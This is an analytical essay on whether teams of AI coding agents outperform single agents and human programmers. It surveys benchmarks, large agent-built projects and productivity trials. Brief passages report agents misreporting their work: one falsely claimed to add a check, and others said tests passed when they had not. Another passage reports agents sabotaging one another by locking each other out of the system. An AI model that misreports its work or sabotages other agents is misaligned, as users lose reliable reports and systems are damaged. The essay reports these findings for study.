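A better test is to change the framework and the model separately. Cemri and colleagues provide figures for this from 400 runs with two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and the older, smaller CodeLlama 7B. There were apparently 100 runs of each combination:

| Runs in which agents... | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
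| Did not recognise completion | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Disobeyed requirements | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
| Drifted from the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Checked incorrectly | 12 | 32 | 69 | 56 |

Some of these differences clearly come from the framework. With Qwen, agents failed to recognise completion in 94 runs of ChatDev but only three of MetaGPT. Other differences come from the model. ChatDev's agents drifted from the task in 76 runs with CodeLlama and nine with Qwen. MetaGPT's advantage in recognising completion mostly disappears with the weaker model, so the framework's effect also depends on the model. The E2EDev results from the previous section also suggest that the model has a large effect, since ChatDev met 11% of the requirements with Qwen-7B and 43% with GPT-4o. This evidence supports the claim that organisation matters, but does not establish that it matters more than the model.

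*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on some organisational remedies. It examined 3,211 debates between agents that ended with a wrong answer after more than one round. The tasks included short programming problems and questions about medicine, finance and ethics. Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of these debates, and the way they reached agreement was flawed in 83.4%.

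The first figure is largely to be expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always left some error uncorrected. The comparison with 500 successful debates, none of them about programming, is more useful. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of the debates in each group, but the agents kept to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. The successful teams therefore made reasoning mistakes about as often as the others, but were much better at abandoning a wrong interpretation.

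Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on the failure rate, and going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce it. Teams whose agents all used the same model had more trouble correcting errors than mixed teams. Pitre and colleagues think this may be because agents using the same model share blind spots. Access to outside information brought by far the largest improvement. When agents could look up evidence for questions that required several facts, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. The closest equivalent in programming is probably running the program against tests that someone else wrote. Pitre and colleagues caution that their debates do not fully represent agents that develop software, which must also manage files and tools.

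Some failures come from bugs in the software that connects the agents rather than from what the agents write to each other. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 resolved problem reports from 21 projects, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and selected 944 that concerned the use of several agents. The most common problems were in coordinating the agents and carrying out their steps. The most frequent causes were faulty workflows, poor connections to tools and problems with memory.

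In one report about CrewAI, another framework, a manager agent sent structured data to a component that accepted only plain text. The developer proposed a fixed message format. A better model might avoid sending the wrong format, but changing the code that carries the message is more reliable. These reports can't show how often such faults ruin a program, since users don't report every failure and the study excluded reports that were still open. They do support Cemri and colleagues' point that some failures need ordinary software engineering rather than a better model.

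## Whether agent teams help on large projects

Most comparisons so far used small programs, which a model can read in full before each change. At roughly ten tokens per line, a program of 100,000 lines would take about a million tokens, not counting plans, notes and error messages. Someone who doubts that a team helps with a small game may therefore still expect one to help with a web browser or a compiler.

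Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent teams. Larger tasks need more kinds of skill, and the instructions for these skills start to conflict and compete for space in one agent's prompt. But they also warn that one agent's mistake can spread through a team until its source is hard to identify.

A single agent can work on a large program without reading it all at once, by searching the files, opening the few it needs and keeping notes for later. It can't work on two faults at the same time, though, so a team could finish sooner. A team could also leave each agent less to read. Both benefits depend on dividing the work suitably.

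### Dividing work by role or by component

ChatDev divides the work by role. Its programmer, reviewer and tester all work on the same program, so each needs to understand all of it. They also take turns, so adding roles does not speed up development.

A team can instead divide the work by component. In a compiler, one agent might write the part that reads the source code while another writes the part that produces machine instructions. The agents work at the same time, and each mainly reads the code for its own part.

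The parts then have to fit together. Programmers usually keep their code in a shared repository, most often managed with a program called Git. Each person changes a private copy and then merges the changes into the shared version. If two people have changed the same lines differently, Git reports a merge conflict that someone has to resolve. Git does not detect when two changes affect different lines but rely on contradictory assumptions.

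Coordination work can also grow much faster than the team, because *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Three agents form 3 pairs, 16 form 120, and 1,000 form 499,500. Fred Brooks used this formula in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* to help explain why adding people to a late software project can make it later. In a hierarchy where 15 helpers talk only to a lead, the 16 agents need 15 connections instead of 120, but the lead has to deal with all 15 helpers and may hold them up.

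### Two agents on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much performance suffers when two agents have to coordinate. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each task is to add two features to the same version of a library. In one task, the first feature changes how the library saves images, and the second adds a backup to the same saving code.

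The researchers wrote tests for every feature and a joint solution that passes all of them, which confirmed that the features can coexist. In 77.3% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged, so the agents usually have to coordinate.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't look at the partner's files. After at most 100 actions per agent, Git merges their changes, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent is given both features to build.

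Across five models, pairs of agents succeeded 30% less often on average than single agents. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks let agents put more effort into coordinating, while on the hardest tasks single agents mostly failed too.

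In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, so each added agent reduced success by about a third. Success would have fallen faster if it had depended on every pair of agents independently working well together. Four agents form six pairs, and with a 68.6% chance for each pair, they would have succeeded only 10% of the time (0.686⁶). Some of the loss may not come from coordination, since each extra agent presumably brought another feature that had to pass its tests.

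### Why the pairs failed

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, yet they succeeded no more often than pairs that could not communicate. The messages did prevent some merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Naming exact files and line numbers also helped.

But agreeing on who edits which lines does not settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines between them but never discussed which values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

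Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent had explained its plans clearly, but its partner did not take them into account. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as an agent asking which approach its partner preferred and getting no answer.

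The agents could not see each other's files, so they could not check such reports. Human programmers who share a repository can check them, so some of the gap may come from the rules of the experiment rather than from poor teamwork.

Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, where they say adding people usually improves productivity. But their experiments compare only language models, and Brooks argued that extra people can slow a project down. The features are also small, based on code changes of fewer than 200 lines, and a human manager might well give two overlapping ones to one person. CooperBench is good evidence that coordination has drawbacks, but its tasks are too small to show whether a team's advantages outweigh them on a large project.

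### Newer models and a lead agent

In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) reported new results on the benchmark's website for agents that ran on GPT-5.5 and could exchange code through Git.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member, with a shared task list and notes | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

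Two equal agents were now only five percentage points behind one agent. Either the better model or the agents' access to each other's code could explain the improvement. Git also led to a new mistake in 32% of the equal pairs. Both agents copied each other's changes and submitted identical code, and one of the two features disappeared.

The team with a lead did better than the single agent. Its score would still be higher, at 60%, if all 16 missing runs had failed. The lead wrote one feature, the member wrote the other, and the lead then combined them. Conflicts occurred in 79% of these teams, but the lead resolved most of them. When a team failed, it was usually because the combined program could not start the tests.

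The team did much worse without its shared records. In a trial, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the shared notes. The last result is well below the single agent's usual rate. However, removing a protocol that required the lead to remind the member to mark tasks as done slightly raised the score.

The team was not faster. The member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then needed about as long again to combine and test the code. Two agents probably also used more tokens than one, although the researchers had no token counts for these runs. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, the problem that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov raised. Extra computation can't explain all of it, though, because the two equal agents also had more computation and did worse than one agent.

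### Up to 80 agents and a fantasy game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of larger teams on a larger program. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Some teams received only general instructions to work together. Others had set groups, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers, or had a chief executive agent that assigned the work.

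The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at a speed suited to people, and their interfaces were hard to understand. This is direct evidence that ChatDev's company roles would not help much at a larger scale, although the games were judged only by whether people liked them.

The models differed in how they shared code. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 sets of changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents worked on the same files.

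Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Thirty copies of a model may therefore all start the same work unless each is assigned a different task.

The problem is much smaller when the parts of a job are independent. Anthropic had a team of 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share their findings on a forum. In the core code, the team found about as many flaws per token as agents that each searched an assigned section alone. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, nine of which the team had missed. The team used about four times as many tokens as the separate agents and also searched outside the core code.

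### Large projects that teams completed

Several teams have nevertheless produced very large programs in 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having agents write a compiler for the programming language C. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes using agents to build a web browser.

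Other teams wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two such projects at Anthropic, both proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. The original human proof fills about 15,000 pages.

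| Project | Agents | Time | Cost or tokens | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, January | Hundreds at once | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Set the goal, designed the team and its prompts | Over 1 million lines; mostly runs, not meant for outside use |
| C compiler, February | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Set the requirements, built and improved the tests | 100,000 lines; can build Linux, but still relies on another compiler for some steps |
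| Fermat, September | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | A researcher directed the work | Complete proof, 13 million lines |
| Simple groups, October | Dozens | 24 days | – | Engineers and mathematicians directed the work | Complete proof, 43.1 million lines |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | Supplied the statements to prove, then gave no direction | Complete proof, about 2 million lines |

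Line counts are a poor measure of achievement. The later of the two Fermat proofs establishes the same theorem as the earlier one in about a seventh as many lines.

### The compiler and the browser

Carlini's 16 agents had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to the repository. If another agent tried to claim the same task, Git forced it to choose a different one. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different failure.

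This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. That was one large task, so all 16 agents met the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel did not work, the fault had to involve that selection, and switching some of those files back to GCC narrowed it down. Different agents could then look for different bugs, though Carlini, rather than the agents, had found this way to divide the work.

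The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried, including one for GCC. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, was generally impressed by the code.

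At Cursor, Lin first gave all the agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Agents kept their claims too long or failed to release them, which left others waiting, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. A different claiming system ended the waiting, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

In the arrangement that worked, planner agents studied the code and created tasks, and worker agents each carried out one task without talking to other workers. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. This arrangement divides work by role as well as by component, but each worker handles only a small part of the program, unlike ChatDev's programmer.

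Lin also tried an agent that checked the other agents' work and resolved conflicts, but dropped it because it delayed them. In CooperBench, a similar agent improved the results. Scale may explain the difference, since one agent can manage to combine two features but not the work of hundreds of agents.

The Decoder reports that Cursor attributes the benefit of a later agent team less to parallel work than to giving planners and workers separate contexts, so each agent has a shorter record to read. This gives some support to the argument that large projects need several agents because there is so much to read.

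Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up on the browser, describes the agents' work as almost entirely runnable but says that Cursor expected imperfections. The developer Simon Willison mentions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that he was able to try the browser.

### The proofs

Proofs in Lean are unusually easy to divide. Once the team has written an intermediate statement exactly, one agent can prove it while another uses it elsewhere, and neither needs to read the other's proof. In ordinary software, the description of a component rarely captures everything that other components depend on.

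The first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones and which pieces are ready to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports 29,500 intermediate theorems in the finished proof.

For the November project, Martin and colleagues replaced Prove2Me with Git and a shared database, in which agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. One lead divided the problem among 999 helpers. The team finished about nine times as fast as the first one, but it also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof, so the number of agents alone can't explain its speed. The agents were putting known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. They did not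 produce a new proof of the theorem, as Imperatrice (2026) points out in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*.

Axiom's agents started from a blueprint of the classification proof. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the work consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The agents could not simply translate the published proof, because it contained 34 notable problems that the team had to resolve. People were heavily involved, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

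### What these teams had that ChatDev lacked

The clearest difference between the projects is whether the agents had an exact way to check their work. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, and Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. ChatDev's tester had little more than Python's error messages. The fantasy game had no exact test of whether it was enjoyable to play, and its results were the worst. The browser falls in between.

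However, a checker only helps with the properties it checks. Carlini's tests measured correctness much better than speed, and the compiler's output was correct far more often than it was fast. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

All five projects also had a shared repository. ChatDev instead passes the latest version of the program from one conversation to the next. This works because only its programmer writes code, but it prevents several agents from working on the program at once.

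A human lead was less common. People directed the September Fermat proof and the classification proof, but the November proof and most of the work on the compiler had nobody directing individual agents. Even then, people had already decided what counted as success. Agents can behave badly when nobody does this. In another Anthropic experiment, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none of them knew about the others at first. They began to sabotage one another, in some runs by locking each other out of the system. Agents running on Mythos 5, a newer model, reached a truce in 98% of runs.

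These projects also used much better models than GPT-3.5, which ChatDev used in its first experiments. Carlini also gave the compiler task to earlier Claude models. One of them, Opus 4.5, could write a working compiler, but not one that could compile large real projects. Better models may therefore account for much of the progress. A fair test would give ChatDev's roles a current model, a shared repository and the same tests.

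None of the five reports compares the team with a single agent doing the whole project. A single agent could have run Carlini's nearly 2,000 sessions one after another, because each session started afresh and relied on notes and the repository. At the same pace, it would have needed up to 32 weeks instead of two. Similarly, one agent would have needed more than three years for the work on Fermat's Last Theorem that took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours. These are upper limits, because agents in a team spend some time waiting, duplicating work and resolving conflicts. Still, a team that wastes half its effort can finish a large project months earlier than a single agent, even if its code is no better.

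## The claimed savings over human programmers

For a customer, whether agents cost less than a human programmer matters more than how many agents wrote the program. ChatDev became famous for the claim that it could produce a program in under seven minutes for less than a dollar.

### The 2023 comparison

Qian and colleagues spent an average of $0.2967 on each program, $0.1569 for text and $0.1398 for images. On average, ChatDev took 409.84 seconds to produce a program, and each program had 131.61 lines of code. The text cost is consistent with the token counts given earlier. At the time, OpenAI charged $0.003 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.004 per 1,000 tokens written for the long-context version of GPT-3.5, so about 36,900 tokens read and 11,600 written would cost $0.157.

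Qian and colleagues compared ChatDev's seven minutes with development cycles of "2 to 4 weeks", and its 30 cents with what software companies charge. They did not give the same requests to human programmers. The 2023 paper cites two works for the human times, both with titles about secure software development, and one of them is a literature review. For the costs, it cites three works on cost estimation, published between 1992 and 2016. None of the five titles suggests an experiment that timed people writing small programs like ChatDev's.

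Two to four weeks is also a common length for a sprint, a short work cycle. A team usually makes many changes in one sprint, so its length is a poor estimate of the time one small program takes. The comparison implies that a person writes 132 lines in 10 to 20 working days, or about 7 to 13 lines a day. That rate is plausible for a large system, where design, meetings and testing take up most of the time, but a competent programmer can write a basic Gomoku game in far less than two weeks.

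The main text of the 2024 version drops the comparison with human programmers. In it, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that several agents need more tokens and time than one, but they consider the benefits of teams more important than "short-term concerns like time and economic costs". They recommend such systems for prototypes rather than complex real-world applications.

A direct comparison would give agents and people the same job. The Remote Labor Index does this with freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, and human judges compare the results. When the index came out, the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's in 2.5% of projects. Human Progress, which reposted a later announcement, gives 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The projects also include work other than software. In a bathroom redesign described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant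 Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed this, so the cost of using an agent should include the client's time for checking.

### What a working program costs

A fairer estimate of the cost is

*C* = *G* + *S* + *V* + *pR*,

where *G* is the cost of generating the program, *S* the cost of writing the specification, *V* the cost of checking the result, *p* the probability that the program fails the check, and *R* the cost of repairing it. The 2023 comparison includes only *G*, although Qian and colleagues advise users to review the code.

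The estimates of the other terms are for a program of about 130 lines and assume that a programmer's time costs $50 an hour. METR, the organisation that publishes the time horizons, paid developers this rate in a trial in late 2025, after paying $150 in an earlier one. Both figures are payments to study participants, not official wage statistics. The hours in the table are also assumptions. The failure rate comes from the Berkeley study, in which ChatDev with GPT-4o failed 20 of 30 tasks.

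| Term | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | ChatDev's 2023 average | $0.30 |
| Specification | Half an hour | $25.00 |
| Checking | One hour | $50.00 |
| Repair | Two-thirds chance of three hours' work | $100.00 |
| Total | | $175.30 |

Repair makes up 57% of the total cost and generation less than 0.2%. If only 13.33% of programs needed repair, which is the share that failed to run in 2023, the expected cost of repair would fall to $20 and the total to about $95. On these assumptions, checking is the largest cost whenever fewer than one program in three fails.

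A programmer working without agents also needs the specification, so a program that takes *h* hours to write and test costs $25 + $50*h*. ChatDev, at $175.30, would therefore save money only on programs that take a person more than about three hours. A program that takes an eight-hour day costs $425 with a human programmer, or 2.4 times as much as with ChatDev. Comparing two weeks' pay ($4,000 for 80 hours) with 30 cents instead gives a factor of about 13,500. An hourly rate of $150 would raise both totals but hardly change the break-even point.

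The user could also discard a faulty program and ask for another. If each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of success, getting a correct program takes three attempts on average. The fees for these come to 89 cents, but checking the programs costs $150, so the total is almost the same as with repair. Automatic tests would make checking cheaper, but someone has to write them.

The formula also shows that fees are a weak objection to using a team for small programs if the team makes fewer mistakes. Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) found in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* that multi-agent set-ups used 6.36 times as much energy as a single query on average, but even six times ChatDev's generation cost is under $2. A team that reduced the failure rate by ten percentage points would save $15 in expected repairs. A stronger objection is that ChatDev usually met fewer requirements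 than a single agent in the E2EDev results.

Using a team of agents can also affect how much work it takes to check the code. In the 2024 evaluation, ChatDev's programs averaged 144 lines, while those of GPT-Engineer, a single agent, averaged 70. Someone has to read the extra lines, though they may include useful features.

The cost of generating code becomes significant for large projects. The C compiler described earlier cost just under $20,000 in model fees, enough to pay a programmer $50 an hour for about 400 hours.

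### Trials of programmers' time

The hours in this example are guesses, but several experiments have measured how long programming takes with and without AI. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an experiment from May and June 2022 with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types. The participants were freelancers whose pay depended partly on how fast they finished. Each participant's time ran until their code first passed all 12 tests.

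In a trial of Copilot, participants who had the tool needed 56% less time to write a very simple web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report this figure in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, but object that the task was unrepresentative and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The same objections apply to ChatDev's board games, so the trial is fairly good evidence about programs of that kind. But the tests were ready-made, so participants didn't have to work out how to check the code.

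To get evidence from ordinary work, Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One task was to fix a sentence-splitting function that treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence.

The developers first listed their tasks and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided for nearly all of the 246 tasks whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included changes that other developers requested when they reviewed the code. It therefore covered much of what the ChatDev comparison leaves out. The measure was

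change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. They caution that many of these are specific to the setting, where people worked on large projects they knew very well. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a new program of 130 lines. It provides stronger evidence that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

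The tools have since improved greatly. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number in the table means people finished sooner with AI.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
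|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR (2026) believes the trial probably underestimates the savings. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. The lower pay probably discouraged some people too.

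*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, examined how much the choice of tasks mattered. It estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, although no analysis can measure the saving on tasks that developers never submitted.

Other methods produce much larger estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. In another study, METR (2026) used a model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code session records would have taken without AI. For seven staff members, the estimated savings ranged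 from a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR did not observe anyone doing the work without AI in either study, and the first trial gives good reason to distrust such estimates.

Newer models seem to help more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot had no group without AI, so it compares the two models but doesn't measure how much time either saves over unaided work.

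### How often people correct agents

Developers spend some of their time with coding agents correcting them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions of ordinary use from 1,639 software projects. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which an agent's work diverged from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. After a second check, 16,118 episodes remained. There were about 13 episodes per 100 developer messages in code editors and about five in command-line tools.

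In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 27% it misunderstood what the developer wanted. In 23%, it misreported its own work, for example by saying that tests had passed when they had not, so it is risky to leave the work unchecked even when the agent reports success. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, with no damage to the software or other systems.

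Tang and colleagues also report that 91.49% of visible fixes came only after the developer objected. This percentage covers only the 1,504 episodes (9.33%) that had a visible fix. The logs do not show how the rest ended, so the share of all the agents' mistakes that people had to correct is unknown. The method counts only episodes with an objection, so it misses any mistake that a developer fixed without objecting. The number of episodes per message fell over time, which suggests that correcting the agents is taking developers less work.

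Baumann and colleagues, in a study that Tang and colleagues cite, found that users objected in 41% of turns. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies, since one episode can contain several objections and Tang and colleagues discarded cases with weak evidence. Baumann and colleagues also found that 44% of the code agents wrote remained in the version that developers finally saved. People discard much of their own code too, so this figure alone does not show that agents are more wasteful.

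Checking can also limit the gains across a whole company. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but software output rose by less because reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* likewise reports that developers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software.

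Most of this evidence concerns people who use an AI assistant or a single agent. Some developers in METR's second trial ran several agents at once, but METR considers their recorded times unreliable because the developers often did other work while waiting. The trials therefore give a rough idea of how much human time agent-written code requires, but they don't show whether a team like ChatDev's would require more or less.

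### Programs nobody would have paid for

Even with all these costs, generating software can be worthwhile for the many small programs that do not exist because nobody would pay a programmer a few hundred dollars to write them. For example, a teacher might want a quiz on one week's vocabulary. Suppose she spends 15 minutes writing the request and trying out the program, and discards it if it doesn't work. If her time is also worth $50 an hour, each attempt costs $12.80, including ChatDev's fees. With a one-in-three chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile if she values a working quiz at more than about $38, which would pay for less than an hour of a programmer's work.

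The attempt is cheap because she checks the program only briefly and never repairs it. This is reasonable for a quiz, where a mistake does little harm, but not for a program that handles payments or medical records.

This kind of use may also explain part of the gap in the survey between speed and value. If people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, they can finish many more tasks without producing proportionately more value. Some developers in METR's second trial reported choosing different tasks when they had agents. The extra programs are a benefit, but they don't save the cost of a programmer, because nobody would have hired one to write them. If other teachers come to rely on the quiz, someone will have to do the checking and repairs that its first user skipped.

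## Agent-built versions of human-written projects

Agents save money only if their program can do the job of one that a person would have written. To check this most directly, researchers take a human-written program, describe what it does, have agents rebuild it from that description, and compare the two versions.

### Twelve Java projects

Donato and colleagues started with the 1,000 Java projects from 2025 that had the most stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, so it probably didn't include these projects. About 68% of the projects counted as trivial, 19% as simple, 9% as moderate and 4% as complex. Donato and colleagues picked three at random from each group.

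Few open-source projects come with a formal specification, so GPT-5 wrote one for each project from its introductory page and the developers' documentation comments in the code. Donato and colleagues then checked by hand that the specifications did not reveal details such as class names.

GPT-5 built every project five times in each of three set-ups. In the first, it worked alone and wrote the code directly from the specification. In the second, a sequential team, a planning agent divided the work into 34 to 54 tasks on average, invented roles for about six to eight agents, and had each agent pass a summary of its work to the next. The third set-up, which ran on ChatDev 2.0, added a review loop in which an assessment agent compared the code with the specification and the planning agent turned any problems found into new tasks.

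| Set-up | Classes that compile | Scenarios represented | Likeness to the original (0 to 1) | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 31% | 61% | 0.21 | $0.20 to $0.28 |
| Sequential team | 22% | 55% | 0.33 | $0.71 to $1.40 |
| Team with review loop | 40% | 78% | 0.43 | $0.56 to $1.05 |

Dividing the work among agents did not help by itself. The sequential team cost at least 3.5 times as much as GPT-5 alone, and fewer of its classes compiled. The review loop seems to have helped, but only the team with the loop ran on ChatDev 2.0, and Donato and colleagues note that a platform's prompts can change how agents behave. That team also cost about three to four times as much as GPT-5 alone, so the comparison was not on equal budgets.

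The results for each size of project are less tidy. Dividing the length of the new code by its reported ratio to the original gives the approximate length of the originals:

| Group | Original, lines | Team with review loop, lines | Ratio | Scenarios, team with loop | Scenarios, GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 750 | 636 | 0.85 | 86% | 94% |
| Simple | 14,500 | 1,069 | 0.07 | 67% | 56% |
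| Moderate | 35,000 | 1,027 | 0.03 | 85% | 32% |
| Complex | 100,000 | 1,140 | 0.01 | 72% | 61% |

The team wrote about 1,000 lines for any project that wasn't trivial, however long the original was, so the ratio falls to 0.01 as the originals get longer. More review did not fix this, even though the loop always ran for the maximum of ten rounds on complex projects. The assessment agent was apparently still finding problems when the software stopped it.

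The results don't clearly show that the loop's advantage grows with the size of the project, as Donato and colleagues write. Its lead over GPT-5 alone in scenarios is −8, 11, 53 and 11 percentage points across the four size groups, and three projects per group are too few to establish a trend. The overall averages also give each group equal weight, although most of the projects on GitHub's list were trivial. If the groups are weighted by their actual shares, the team with the loop represents about 82% of scenarios and GPT-5 alone about 80%.

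### What the measures mean

Compilation is the strictest of the three measures, but it can make code look worse than it is, because a single missing import that a developer could add in seconds stops a class from compiling. Unlike ChatDev's original team, these agents received no error messages, so the study does not test everything ChatDev can do. Code that compiles may also not work correctly. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which tests current-style coding agents on modernising 21 existing projects, at least 95% of the results built successfully with every agent, but the best agent passed only 48.2% of the tests.

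Two other models produced the scenario score. Claude Code read the specification and both versions of the code, then listed the scenarios each version seemed to handle, such as asking for a new password when a user enters an expired one. ChatGPT 5.4 then matched the two lists. The score is the share of the original's scenarios that also appeared in the new version.

For complex projects, the agent-built code scores 72% with about 1% of the original's length. But 1,140 lines are unlikely to do most of what 100,000 lines do. When Donato and colleagues read the code, they found that it treated some features very superficially and drastically simplified access control. The score also covers only behaviour in the specification, so omitting behaviour the developers never documented could not lower it.

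Likeness to the original has a different weakness. Donato and colleagues used JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarism in program code. For each class *g* that the agents wrote, they found the most similar class *o* in the original and then took the average over all *n* new classes:

*L* = (1/*n*) Σ max *s*(*g*, *o*),

where the sum runs over the new classes, the maximum runs over the original ones, and *s* is JPlag's similarity score. A class that the agents failed to write does not appear in this formula. If they wrote one class and it matched one of the 600 or so in a complex project, *L* would be 1.

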